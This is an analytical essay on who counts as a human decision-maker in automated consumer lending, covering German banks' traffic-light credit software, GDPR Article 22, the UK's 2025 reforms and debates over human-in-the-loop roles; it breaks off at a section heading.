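# Who counts as a human decision-maker in automated lending: closeness to the decision and the ability to influence it

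## How a consumer loan is decided and why it matters whether a person decided it

A consumer loan is money lent to a private person, who repays it with interest, usually in monthly instalments. Before agreeing, the bank or other lender estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. Most lenders now use both software and staff to do this. They buy a credit score, a number that estimates this likelihood from data about the applicant and similar people. Their own software combines the score with other information and recommends an answer. Employees enter the data, pass the answer on, and in some cases decide for themselves.

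With so many people involved, it can be hard to name the person who refused a loan, or to tell whether any person did. Researchers and lawyers use the term "human in the loop" for a person who takes part in a process that software otherwise carries out, but they disagree about which stages of the process count. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of German consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) would count only people whose contribution significantly affects the quality of the decision. They expect that judging significance will involve how close the contribution is to the decision and how much the person can influence it. They think both depend on the particular lending process.

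In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law gives applicants extra rights when software alone makes a decision about them, so a lender's duties depend on what part its staff play in the decision.

### From the application form to the answer

Züger and colleagues reconstructed how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about one million euros, a common limit above which banks involve more people.

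A loan application begins when the applicant fills in a form online or visits a branch, where a bank employee called a front-desk adviser enters the details. Some applicants go through an outside adviser, who may work independently or together with the bank. Applicants' input errors are a common obstacle to a successful application. The form also limits what the bank can learn. One banker complained that online forms have fixed fields and no space for free text, so applicants can't explain unusual circumstances.

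The bank then assesses the applicant using an internal rating and an external credit score. The internal rating draws on the bank's records of the applicant's income, expenses and account transactions. The credit score, which the bank uses even for long-standing customers, comes from a credit reference agency, a company that collects payment data and sells credit scores to lenders. In Germany, this is usually SCHUFA. The score draws on past payment defaults, the number of credit cards and the number of current loans, as well as data from third parties such as mobile phone companies.

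The bank's software calculates the applicant's creditworthiness from both sources and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the adviser refers the application to a risk analyst, who examines and decides the case. Bankers call this the four-eyes principle, because a second person looks at the file. The analyst can weigh criteria that the software leaves out and decide largely independently of its recommendation.

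It is less clear how far an adviser may depart from a green or red light. Züger and colleagues write that front-desk staff, and especially risk analysts, have a mandate to override the software's recommendation. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a shorter account from the same project published by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, describes a more limited role for advisers. It reports that approval or rejection follows immediately when the risk falls within a predefined range, and that advisers decide only in exceptional cases and have no authority to do so where the data are clear.

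The two accounts are consistent if the adviser's real power is to take a case out of the standard process, as the interview examples suggest. One employee recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. A colleague found their situation understandable and said to do everything manually, and the bank made the loan. Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the payment easily covered the gap. The software could use only his current income, which was zero, so it would have produced a negative result every time. The adviser said staff can overrule such a result, but somebody first has to notice that the case does not fit the standard process.

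Employees can also depart from the software's result to the applicant's disadvantage. A financial researcher told the team about a lender that rejects even consumer loans with good figures when the employee has a bad gut feeling, although this happens more often with property loans.

### The people who shape the recommendation

The adviser and the analyst handle the individual file. Other people determine what the software will make of it.

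The bank's managers set the rules, influenced by interest rates, anti-discrimination law, the legal requirements for automated systems and, at present, a shortage of skilled staff. IT staff then turn the rules into software. A manager who raises the minimum income for a green light changes the result for every later applicant whose income is near the minimum, without seeing any of them, and a programmer who mistranslates the rule can do the same by accident. People at the credit reference agency have a comparable influence from outside the bank, because how they build the score affects what every lender that buys it sees.

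Auditors review the lending process after loans have been decided. They come from the bank's internal audit department, outside audit firms, BaFin (Germany's financial supervisory authority) and the European Central Bank. They examine staffing levels, compliance with the law, and new products or processes. According to Züger and colleagues, the bank promptly deals with any weakness they find. An audit can therefore change how the bank treats later applicants, but it is a poor remedy for someone already refused, because auditors do not hear appeals on individual loans.

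Züger and colleagues add the applicant to the people who affect the decision. An adviser in a branch helps fit an applicant's complicated circumstances into the right fields of the form, but online the applicant does this alone. Züger and colleagues suggest that further automation could make applicants themselves the human in the loop. This is a reasonable description of who affects the outcome, but it would be a perverse reading of the law, since applicants could then lose protection against automated refusal simply because they had typed in the application.

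The study describes several intertwined loops, one for building the score, one for revising the bank's rules and one for deciding each application. HIIG reports that no individual or institution has a complete overview of the process, which becomes a problem when someone has to step in and correct an unusual case.

### Fixed rules and learned models

How much of a recommendation a person wrote depends on the kind of software behind it.

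A rule-based program follows instructions written by people. For example, a rule might show a red light if the applicant's monthly income after fixed expenses is less than twice the instalment. Anyone who wants to know why an applicant got a red light can look up the rule and ask the manager who approved it why it requires twice the instalment.

A machine-learned model gets its numbers from past cases. Developers feed a computer the records of earlier loans, each with some facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. An algorithm then searches for the weights that best fit this history. One of the simplest methods, logistic regression, estimates the probability of repayment *p* as

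*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of current loans, and each *b* is a weight that the algorithm has fitted to the old loans. A larger *x* raises the estimate if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. People don't pick the individual weights, but they do pick the records, the facts that go in, and the value of *p* above which the lender will approve. If there are only a few weights, an analyst can see which fact lowered the estimate. A large model may have millions, which makes it much harder to explain a single refusal.

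The same lending process can use both kinds of software. "If the score is below 90, show red" is a fixed rule, but the score may come from a statistical model at the credit reference agency. A bank can therefore truthfully call its own software rule-based while relying heavily on a number that no one at the bank could calculate by hand.

The German interviewees described rule-based systems whose rules follow from decisions by the bank's management. HIIG's summary of December 2025 likewise states that rigid if-then systems predominate and that adaptive AI is not yet widespread in checking creditworthiness. This is useful evidence about the interviewees' institutions but weak evidence about lending in general. It comes from a single project that interviewed 19 experts in Germany, so it can't show what share of lenders use machine learning or language models. It is also getting old, since HIIG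 first published the text in German in April 2025.

The interviews also call for care because staff who worked with the recommendations every day called the system "AI", while managers explained that it ran on fixed rules and had learned nothing from data. Some experts directly involved in lending considerably overestimated what their systems could do. The managers probably know better what software the banks ran, because the rules came from them. But an adviser's mistaken belief about the system can also affect individual decisions. HIIG warns that an employee who does not know what produces a red light may accept it too readily or distrust it too much.

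### The three conditions of Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or likely behaviour, as in credit scoring. The article applies only if three conditions are all met.

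There must be a decision, and granting or refusing a loan clearly is one. Lawyers long disagreed about whether a credit reference agency also makes a decision when it only calculates a score. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that it does, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and a decision on a consumer loan almost always will. Granting a loan creates a contract, which is a legal effect. A refusal may not change the applicant's legal position, but it can prevent them from buying a car or a new boiler. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

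The decision must also rest *solely* on automated processing. If any human contribution at any stage were enough to defeat this condition, Article 22 would never apply, because managers and programmers contribute to every piece of lending software. Some contributions must therefore be too remote or too slight to count. The condition is difficult to apply because Article 22 provides no test for identifying them.

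When all three conditions hold, the lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The automated decision must be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, or EU or national law must authorise it and provide safeguards, or the applicant must have given explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a lender that relies on the contract or on consent must also let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data. The GDPR also entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

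If a person made the decision, the lender needs no exception under Article 22 and owes none of these safeguards, though the rest of data protection law and consumer credit law still applies. Lenders therefore have a reason to include a person in the process even if that person contributes little. Züger and colleagues observe that Article 22 has led organisations to include people as a formality in increasingly automated processes. They also take up a criticism from earlier research that an employee who merely rubber-stamps the software's recommendations can end up being blamed for decisions they had no real power to change.

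Under the traffic-light system, whether a person decided can depend on which light the application gets. If someone applies online and the software refuses the loan within seconds, with no employee involved, the decision is solely automated on any reading. Suppose instead that the same applicant sits in a branch and an adviser reads the refusal from a screen. If HIIG is right that advisers have no authority in clear cases, the adviser only passes on the decision, and the lender would struggle to argue that the adviser made it. A yellow light gives the lender a much better case, because a risk analyst looks at the file and can approve or refuse the loan. One credit risk expert insisted to the researchers that in the end "people make the decisions", and the example that followed was of an analyst who approves a loan despite a poor rating. The claim fairly describes the analyst's work, but it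 does not apply to applications that no analyst opens.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A now defines a solely automated decision, which the EU text does not, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The words "in the taking of the decision" are as important as "meaningful" because they refer to the moment when somebody settles the applicant's case. This makes it difficult for a lender to count the managers who approved the rules two years earlier as the human involvement. Anyone applying the test must also consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. An analyst who looks at little besides the credit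 score is therefore weaker evidence of human involvement than one who goes through bank statements and telephones the applicant. Under Article 22D, the government can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

Another part of the same Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. An adviser who could stop a red light but never looks at one might well meet that standard. Article 22A requires involvement, and it is hard to describe an opportunity that nobody uses as involvement.

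Unlike an EU lender, a British lender using ordinary financial data does not have to fit a solely automated loan decision into a short list of exceptions. It needs a lawful basis for using the data, as it would for any other purpose, but it cannot rely on the "recognised legitimate interests" that the 2025 Act added. It must also have safeguards that inform applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

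The law still strictly limits automated decisions that use special categories of data, which include health and ethnic origin. Suppose a lender's software uses a note that illness caused an applicant's missed payments. The lender may leave the decision to the software only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the applicant has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and that in either case there is a substantial public interest in using the sensitive data. A private lender will seldom find the second condition easy to meet.

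For most loans, a finding that no person made the decision has milder consequences for a British lender than for a German one. Both must offer safeguards, but the British lender may continue automating the decision, while the German lender must first establish that it was allowed to automate it. The German lender therefore has a stronger incentive to find a person who can pass as the decision-maker.

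### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment is meant to ease the German lender's problem and concerns the word "necessary" in the exception for contracts. A bank that relies on this exception today can be asked why it is necessary for software to decide some loans when its own risk analysts decide others by hand every day. The bank can answer that it could not otherwise process its volume of applications or give an instant answer online, but whether that amounts to necessity is open to argument.

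The Commission's wording would have settled the argument in the lender's favour by allowing a solely automated decision where it is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A recital added that, if several automated methods work equally well, the lender should use the less intrusive one. The proposal replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The third gives the applicant a right to human intervention, so it would still have mattered whether a person had decided.

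The amendment soon met resistance from the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February, struck out both the new wording and the recital. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, confirms in its *Assessment of the first draft* that this would leave Article 22 as it is, and urges negotiators not to reopen the matter. EDRi objected to the Commission's version because companies could have justified automated decisions more easily whenever a contract was involved.

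Governments did not settle the rest of the package until 21 October 2026, when they agreed on a negotiating position, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. They had taken a planned vote off the agenda shortly before Ireland assumed the Council's presidency in July, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, lists the position's main points, including the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and mentions no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the February deletion having survived but doesn't prove it. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, before the two institutions can negotiate a final text. Until they finish,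 the present Article 22 applies, and a lender in the EU that leaves loan decisions to software under the contract exception still has to show that doing so is necessary.

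## What makes a person's contribution significant

A lender does not need the contract exception if a person made the loan decision. Whom the lender may count as the decision-maker depends partly on what "human in the loop" means, and computer scientists, regulators and legal scholars use the term for different people.

### Who counts under each definition

Computer scientists mostly use "human in the loop" to mean people who make a model more accurate by helping to train it, for example by labelling data or correcting early answers. At a credit reference agency, this could be an employee who goes through old loan records and removes defaults that were really bank errors. Züger and colleagues object that this definition leaves out everyone who works with the system once it is running, including the front-desk adviser and the risk analyst.

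Regulators look instead at human involvement while the system is running. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines "human-in-the-loop" as human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. Taken literally, this excludes the traffic-light system, in which risk analysts step in only when the light is yellow. The Commission added that such intervention is "in many cases" neither possible nor desirable. Züger and colleagues omit "in many cases" when they report this, which makes the Commission sound more opposed to the idea than it was. A small bank could assign a person to every application, but an online lender that promises an answer within seconds can't.

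The Commission described people further from the individual case as "on the loop" if they can intervene in the system's design and monitor its operation, and "in command" if they decide when and how to use it. By these definitions, a bank's IT staff are on the loop and its managers are in command.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in one particular decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, so an employee who approves every recommendation unread still counts. They chose this definition because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they criticise it as misleading. In their words, "it's humans all the way down", because people also design the software, choose its data, act on its conclusions and evaluate it afterwards.

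They also point out that whether a human is in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. If a lift's task is only to travel to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in it. Similarly, nobody in a bank branch is in the loop for a loan if the loop includes only the calculation of a recommendation. If it also includes entering the applicant's details, the adviser is in it, and so is an applicant who fills in the form at home.

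Züger and colleagues wanted a definition that covers all these stages. They use "human in the loop" as an umbrella term for the roles and interactions of people, at any point in the life of an automated decision-making system, that have a significant impact on the quality of its decisions. In an earlier description of the project, HIIG included both a doctor who uses AI for a first assessment of X-rays and a worker who cleans the training data for such a system. The definition also covers ordinary rule-based software, as it must to apply to the German banks.

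Züger and colleagues count human contributions at more stages of the process than Crootof and colleagues do, but set a stricter standard for their effect. An employee who approves everything without reading it is in the loop according to Crootof and colleagues, but probably not according to Züger and colleagues. Züger and colleagues would probably include the manager who wrote the lending rules, whom Crootof and colleagues would leave out.

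### The argument for counting only significant contributions

Züger and colleagues do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. Many people, at many stages, affect how a loan application turns out.
2. If all of them were humans in the loop, every automated system would have some, and the term would no longer distinguish one system from another.
3. So only people whose contribution is significant should count.
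4. Whether a contribution is significant depends on the particular process, and the person's closeness to the decision and ability to influence it are likely to matter.

The claim that many people affect the outcome has the best support. The researchers started with the regulators' view that one person responds to one recommendation, but dropped it after repeatedly finding other people who influenced the outcome. Crootof and colleagues reached the same conclusion from legal and engineering literature.

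The term "human decision-maker" would become meaningless if it covered everyone who contributes to a loan decision. The technician who keeps the bank's servers running is necessary for every loan the bank makes, but doesn't influence who gets one. Züger and colleagues want to exclude such contributions, which they call only incidentally relevant.

Significance is not necessarily the right filter. The Commission, like Crootof and colleagues, filters by stage instead and counts only people who work on the individual case. Züger and colleagues reject this because people at other stages can affect the quality of decisions just as much. That is a good reason if the aim is to find out who makes lending better or worse, but a weaker one if the aim is to apply Article 22, because a manager can greatly affect lending without deciding on any particular applicant.

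Züger and colleagues write that general criteria can be given only with reservations, and that closeness to the decision and the ability to influence it are "likely to be relevant". They do not say how to measure either one, how much is enough, whether a person needs both, or what else might matter. They introduce the criteria before they present the interviews and do not go back to test them, so the study has not validated the two as a complete test.

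The insistence on looking at the particular process is easier to defend, because a job title doesn't settle whether someone makes a significant contribution. HIIG distinguishes people who can fully review an automatically prepared decision, people who can only make changes to it, and people who must follow fixed review criteria. Two banks may both employ a "risk analyst", but one can reopen the whole assessment while the other works through a checklist.

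### A significant effect on what?

The definition refers to the quality of decisions. According to Züger and colleagues, a good credit decision for a lender is at least profitable and lawful, and is associated with low default rates. Other standards may also apply, such as the absence of discrimination and arbitrariness, and these standards can conflict. For example, a manager who doubles the minimum income required for a loan may reduce defaults but refuse many people who would have repaid. The manager's contribution is significant either way, because the definition covers both good and bad effects.

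A bigger difficulty is that affecting a decision is different from making it. Suppose a risk analyst spends an hour on a yellow case, phones the applicant, and refuses the loan, but the software would also have refused it if the bank had set it up without a yellow light. Her work has not changed the result, yet she plainly decided the case. Now suppose an adviser types a monthly income of €2,300 instead of €3,200 and the light turns red. The adviser has changed the result without deciding the case.

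The ability to influence helps with both examples. The analyst could have approved the loan, so it makes sense to call her the decision-maker even though the answer would have been the same. Züger and colleagues describe this criterion as a matter of the person's "agency", which suggests influence that somebody can exercise knowingly. That would exclude the adviser's typing error. If this is what they mean, the criterion largely determines which contributions count, and "significant impact" is a misleading name for what they are looking for.

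### What the German interviews can support

The study behind the definition had three rounds. The team first searched the web and the research literature for an overview of consumer lending. It then held a roundtable with 13 experts, including researchers, consumer advocates and people from banks, credit bureaus and non-governmental organisations. Finally, it interviewed 19 experts in 13 interviews, since some institutions brought in people from several departments. According to HIIG, the field analysis took place between May and September 2024.

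Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to consulting, auditing and IT. The other nine came from consumer credit counselling, debt counselling, financial research, law, SCHUFA and BaFin. The researchers transcribed the interviews, labelled passages by theme and grouped the resulting 694 codes into broader categories. After each round, they revised a layered model of the people and systems involved and the connections between them.

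Interviewing people is a sensible way to find out who takes part in lending decisions, because banks publish only fragments of the process. The mix of interviewees also helps, since a debt counsellor has no obvious reason to repeat a bank's account of itself. The finding that several people matter at several stages is therefore fairly secure for the institutions studied.

The study is much weaker on whose contribution is *significant*. The researchers did not watch anyone decide a loan, and they had no data on application outcomes or on which borrowers later repaid. To judge how much an adviser matters, one would want to know how often the result would have been different without the adviser. The interviews show that staff sometimes bypass the software, but not whether they do so in one application in 20 or one in 5,000. Staff are also likely to remember the unusual cases, and they have an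 understandable interest in describing their own judgement as important.

Züger and colleagues acknowledge that interviews give only a partial description and that comparing the present arrangement with fully automated lending was beyond the scope of their study. They still conclude that human knowledge and experience are "indispensable" at the current level of automation, which goes further than their evidence allows. The interviews show that the people involved believe this, and include a few examples of why, but only the missing comparison could show what lending would lose without these people.

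### Nine reasons for including a person

Whether a contribution is significant also depends on the person's intended role. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely specify what that role is. They list nine possible roles, which overlap, and don't claim the list is complete. Each role has a counterpart in lending.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example in lending |
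|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust a result to unusual circumstances, or counter bias | An analyst notices that the software has counted a repaid loan as open |
| Resilience | Take over when the system fails | Staff assess applications by hand during a software outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An adviser explains which debts led to a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person rather than as data | An analyst listens to an applicant's account of a divorce before deciding |
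| Accountability | Answer for the decision | An analyst signs the approval and answers to auditors for it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | A bank adds a sign-off after bad publicity without saying what the employee should check |
| Friction | Slow the process down | An employee must confirm a large loan the next day before the bank pays it out |
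| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A bank keeps an adviser's post although software does all the assessment |
| Interface | Help people and software to deal with each other | An adviser enters the applicant's details and reads out the result |

These roles require different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who is supposed to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached the result, but does not need to be able to change it. An adviser who has no say in whether the bank refuses a loan could therefore still make a significant contribution to explaining refusals.

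The corrective role matters far more than the interface role in determining who made a decision. Crootof and colleagues treat the interface role as an edge case because the person filling it may be in the loop or may only appear to be. They mention a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can answer complaints only by saying that the computer will not allow anything else. An adviser who sees a red light on the screen and has no authority to override it is in much the same position.

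Putting a person in a corrective role doesn't guarantee good corrections. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud. An audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the accusations were still wrong. The reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between these rates doesn't reliably measure how much they helped.

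Evidence on the justificatory role comes from a 2021 study, cited by Crootof and colleagues, in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them. But the kind of decision-maker had a far smaller effect than whether somebody had collected the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. If loan applicants react the same way, a bank that adds an adviser but keeps relying on a credit reference agency may gain little acceptance.

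### Special cases and yellow lights

Züger and colleagues apply these roles to the two kinds of employee they consider most important, front-desk advisers and risk analysts. They see advisers mainly in the interface and corrective roles, and analysts mainly in the resilience role. They then argue that the list of roles needs two changes to fit lending.

They would add a "special case handling role" for people who have the mandate and ability to recognise cases the software cannot deal with and handle them differently. Their evidence is the parents on parental leave and the man living on severance pay until his pension began. They contrast such staff with the welfare caseworkers Jennifer Raso studied in Ontario, who exercised judgement by "manipulating the system". The bank's employees do not have to trick the software, because the bank allows them to bypass it.

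The parental-leave case supports the new role better than the severance case does. In the parental-leave case, staff abandoned the automated path and did everything by hand, which is different from correcting a result. In the severance case, the adviser said that staff can overrule the software's negative answer. That fits the corrective role Crootof and colleagues already describe, which includes adjusting a result to individual circumstances. They give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions and therefore questions a risk estimate that assumes transfusions are available.

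The examples are also limited as evidence about ordinary consumer loans. HIIG describes the parents' loan as a mortgage, and a bank would normally expect to spend more time on a mortgage application than on one for a car loan. Züger and colleagues do not report whether the man with the severance payment got his loan. An employee may also give a case special treatment without considering it carefully. Another adviser told the researchers about a customer whose application looked fine until a colleague objected that the bank had once had a default in the same sector. The colleague went beyond the software's figures but replaced them with a cruder rule.

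Still, the new role is useful because it names the adviser's power to take a case out of the standard process, a power that an organisation chart would not show. If the adviser overlooks an unusual case, nobody who can approve the loan sees the file.

The other change Züger and colleagues propose would widen the resilience role to include the planned referral of uncertain cases to a person. In the original list, a person in this role takes over when the system malfunctions or breaks down, like a pilot when the autopilot fails. When the software gives a yellow light, however, it is working as the bank intended, and the analyst has no error to correct because the software has not given an answer. Züger and colleagues recommend that designers of other systems also refer uncertain cases to a person.

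This seems right, and it makes the analyst a strong candidate for a decision-maker. The analyst has no recommendation to rubber-stamp, although a low credit score in the file may still strongly influence the decision. But the analyst does not choose which cases arrive. If managers narrow the yellow range, the analyst has the same authority over each file but decides fewer loans. A bank could therefore truthfully say that its analysts have wide discretion while sending them very few applications.

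### When closeness and influence disagree

The analyst clearly meets both criteria, being close to the decision and able to change it, but the criteria are much less helpful for classifying other people in the same bank.

Suppose an applicant's income is slightly below the bank's minimum. An adviser sitting across the desk sees the red light and refuses the loan a minute later. The adviser is very close to the decision but, if HIIG is right about clear cases, can't change it. The manager who set the minimum can influence the outcome but is far from the decision. Züger and colleagues do not say whether closeness or influence should prevail.

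If either criterion is enough on its own, both the adviser and the manager count, and almost every automated refusal has a human decision-maker. If a person needs a reasonable amount of both, neither of them counts, and the only human decision about this loan was the rule written in advance. The stricter reading therefore fits Article 22 better. For a researcher choosing whom to interview about unfair lending rules, the looser reading is better because it includes the manager.

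Züger and colleagues accept that people can argue about how much influence is significant. They consider this productive because anyone using the definition has to reflect on who the relevant people are in each case. This is a fair answer for research and for designing a lending process. A bank that has to explain what its advisers add may discover that they add nothing, or that they prevent errors nobody had recorded.

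Judging each case individually is a poor way to settle a dispute between a bank and a refused applicant. The bank knows what its staff can see, what they may change and how often they change it, while the applicant usually knows none of this. If the standard is open-ended, case-by-case judgment will therefore tend to favour the bank.

Crootof and colleagues also insist on context, and warn that generalities on their own are "at best little more than platitudes", but they make a better proposal. They want regulators either to state what the human in the loop is for or to require the organisation using the system to state it. An organisation that refused, or described the role inaccurately, could face fines or a presumption of bad faith. A bank that said its advisers were there to correct errors would have committed itself to giving them the power to do so. What counts as significant would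 still vary from process to process, but the bank could not choose the standard after receiving a complaint.

### How a broad definition could help a lender

A lender might also exploit the breadth of the definition. If a bank's software refused an online application with no employee involved, the bank could answer a complaint by saying that its process has several humans in the loop: the managers who approved the rules, the programmers who tested them and the staff who review them every year. Each may well have a significant effect on the quality of the bank's decisions. If a court treated "human in the loop" as equivalent to human involvement under Article 22, the bank could avoid the article even though no person had looked at the application.

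Züger and colleagues say that any human in the loop should be able to exercise meaningful control, but their definition does not require control. It requires a significant impact, which a programmer can have by making a mistake and an applicant can have by misunderstanding a form. The GDPR does not use the term "human in the loop", so a court need not adopt this definition. The court would do better to keep asking whether a person took part in deciding the case at hand.

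A narrow definition also has a drawback, because it can miss influence exerted earlier in the process. Crootof and colleagues discuss an argument by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale that Article 22 applies only to the final step with significant effects. The article might therefore not cover an earlier step in which software produced a figure that may have largely settled the decision and left the last person little discretion. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed this gap for credit scores, but a regulator who looks only at the last person in the process will still overlook the people who designed it. It makes sense to use the broad definition to find everyone who shaped a lending decision and a narrower one to decide whether the software acted alone.

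### People included to take the blame

A more cynical reason for putting a person next to the software is to have somebody to blame. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is completely automated except for the people who rubber-stamp its results. He argues that the law tends to treat either the human or the machine as responsible, so a company can avoid the rules for automated decisions by adding a person.

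Wagner's examples come from outside lending. He cites research in which drivers of partly self-driving cars took around 10 seconds to resume basic manual control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, far too long to prevent many accidents. He also discusses police officers who search air passengers selected by an algorithm, and content moderators who have a few seconds for each post. In each case, the person is as close to the decision as anyone can be but has very little influence over it, which makes them especially easy to blame.

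Crootof and colleagues include this possibility under the accountability role. They use two terms from earlier research. A "liability sponge" absorbs legal and moral responsibility, and a "moral crumple zone" does so to protect something else, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. They illustrate the danger with the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its navigation system allowed the crew to transfer steering control without realising it, and displayed the change in tiny type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, while the people responsible for developing and deploying the system faced no known consequences.

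Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: too little time, poor qualifications, heavy liability, little support, a person who must adapt to the system, missing information, and a lack of authority that people use in practice. Most of these concern a person's ability to influence the outcome. Heavy liability is suspicious only when the person has little control, since a surgeon is heavily liable but clearly in charge of the operation. Wagner also considers it a bad sign if the person rarely disagrees with the machine. It may be, but a competent analyst with accurate software would also rarely disagree.

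Wagner's argument applies only partly to lending. Article 22 places its duties on the lender as a company, so the bank still has those duties even if an adviser is blamed for reading out an unlawful refusal. The adviser's presence may, however, let the bank argue that the duties never applied. That argument is harder to make than Wagner's account of the law first suggests, because he quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be more than a token gesture.

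Employees can still face informal consequences, for example if a bank holds a bad loan against the analyst who approved it. Züger and colleagues report that fear of serious consequences may make staff less willing to depart from the software's recommendation. They describe no adviser or analyst whom a bank blamed for a decision the software had really made, so this problem is plausible but undocumented in German lending.

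More recent work continues this criticism. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, again ask what options, data and time people get and how much liability they bear for their decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how such arrangements fail, finds that the failures are often outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating". Wagner points to European aviation rules as a model. These rules protect front-line staff from punishment for actions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

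Crootof and colleagues suggest that it is fair to hold a person responsible when that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An analyst with a yellow case may well meet this standard, but an adviser who can only announce a red light does not. A bank that does not let its advisers approve a loan should not be able to name them as the people who refused it.

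## Closeness to the decision

An adviser who reads out a red light is about as close to the refusal as anybody in the bank, but doesn't decide it. Part of the difficulty is that "close" can mean several things. Züger and colleagues name the proximity of a contribution to the decision as a likely criterion, but do not say which kind of proximity they mean. A contribution may be close in time, shortly before the outcome. It may be close causally, with few steps between it and the answer the applicant gets. Or it may be close because the person considered this particular applicant, not just applicants of a certain kind.

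### Time, causal steps and attention to the applicant

In lending, a person can easily be close to a decision in time and in the number of steps leading to it without having considered the applicant. Suppose a bank manager approves a rise in the minimum monthly income from €1,800 to €2,000 at nine in the morning, and at ten the bank's software refuses an applicant who earns €1,900. The manager acted only an hour before the refusal, and the only step in between was a comparison of two numbers. Yet she never saw the application, and she would have made the same change if this person had never applied.

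A clerk at a credit reference agency can be in the opposite position. In March, someone complains that the agency has wrongly recorded an unpaid phone bill. The clerk reads the letters from both sides and leaves the entry in place. In September, the entry lowers the person's credit score, which turns a bank's light red, and the bank refuses a loan. The clerk looked closely at this person's affairs, but did so six months and several steps before the refusal. The clerk was also deciding whether a record was correct, not whether a bank should lend.

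| Person | Time before the refusal | What still had to happen | Attention to this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who raised the minimum income | One hour | The software compared two numbers | None |
| Clerk who upheld the disputed entry | Six months | The agency calculated a score and the bank's software used it | Close, but on a different question |
| Adviser who read out the red light | Less than a minute | Nothing | Some, but perhaps none on whether to lend |
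| Risk analyst who refused a yellow case | None | Nothing | Close, and on whether to lend |

Closeness in time is the easiest of these to prove, because lending software usually logs when things happen, but it is also the least informative. The refusal would have been just as impersonal if the manager had raised the minimum two years earlier.

Counting the causal steps between a person and the result is an unreliable measure of closeness because the number depends on how finely one describes the process. A bank's chart may show a single box marked "assessment" where a programmer would list fifty operations. The count can also hide differences between people's roles. A manager who set the minimum income and an adviser who typed in the applicant's actual income are equally far from the result, because both figures go into the same comparison, even though the manager made a rule and the adviser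 copied a number from a payslip. It is more useful to ask whether anyone further along could still have changed the result. For example, an analyst's recommendation to refuse a loan is not final if a second analyst has to confirm it.

Attention to the applicant is closest to what people ordinarily mean by deciding a case, provided the attention is on whether to grant the loan. An adviser may spend half an hour with an applicant and learn a lot about his family without ever considering whether the bank should lend to him, because the software will decide that.

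Even so, an early decision about an individual can matter a great deal. Suppose a fraud officer concludes that a customer forged his payslips and sets the software to refuse him from then on. Two years later, the customer applies for a loan and is instantly refused. It would be odd to say that the software decided, because the officer made a judgement about lending to this man and nobody has exercised any judgement since. But the officer never considered the new application, which might contain proof that the officer blamed the wrong man.

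### The British regulator's timing rule

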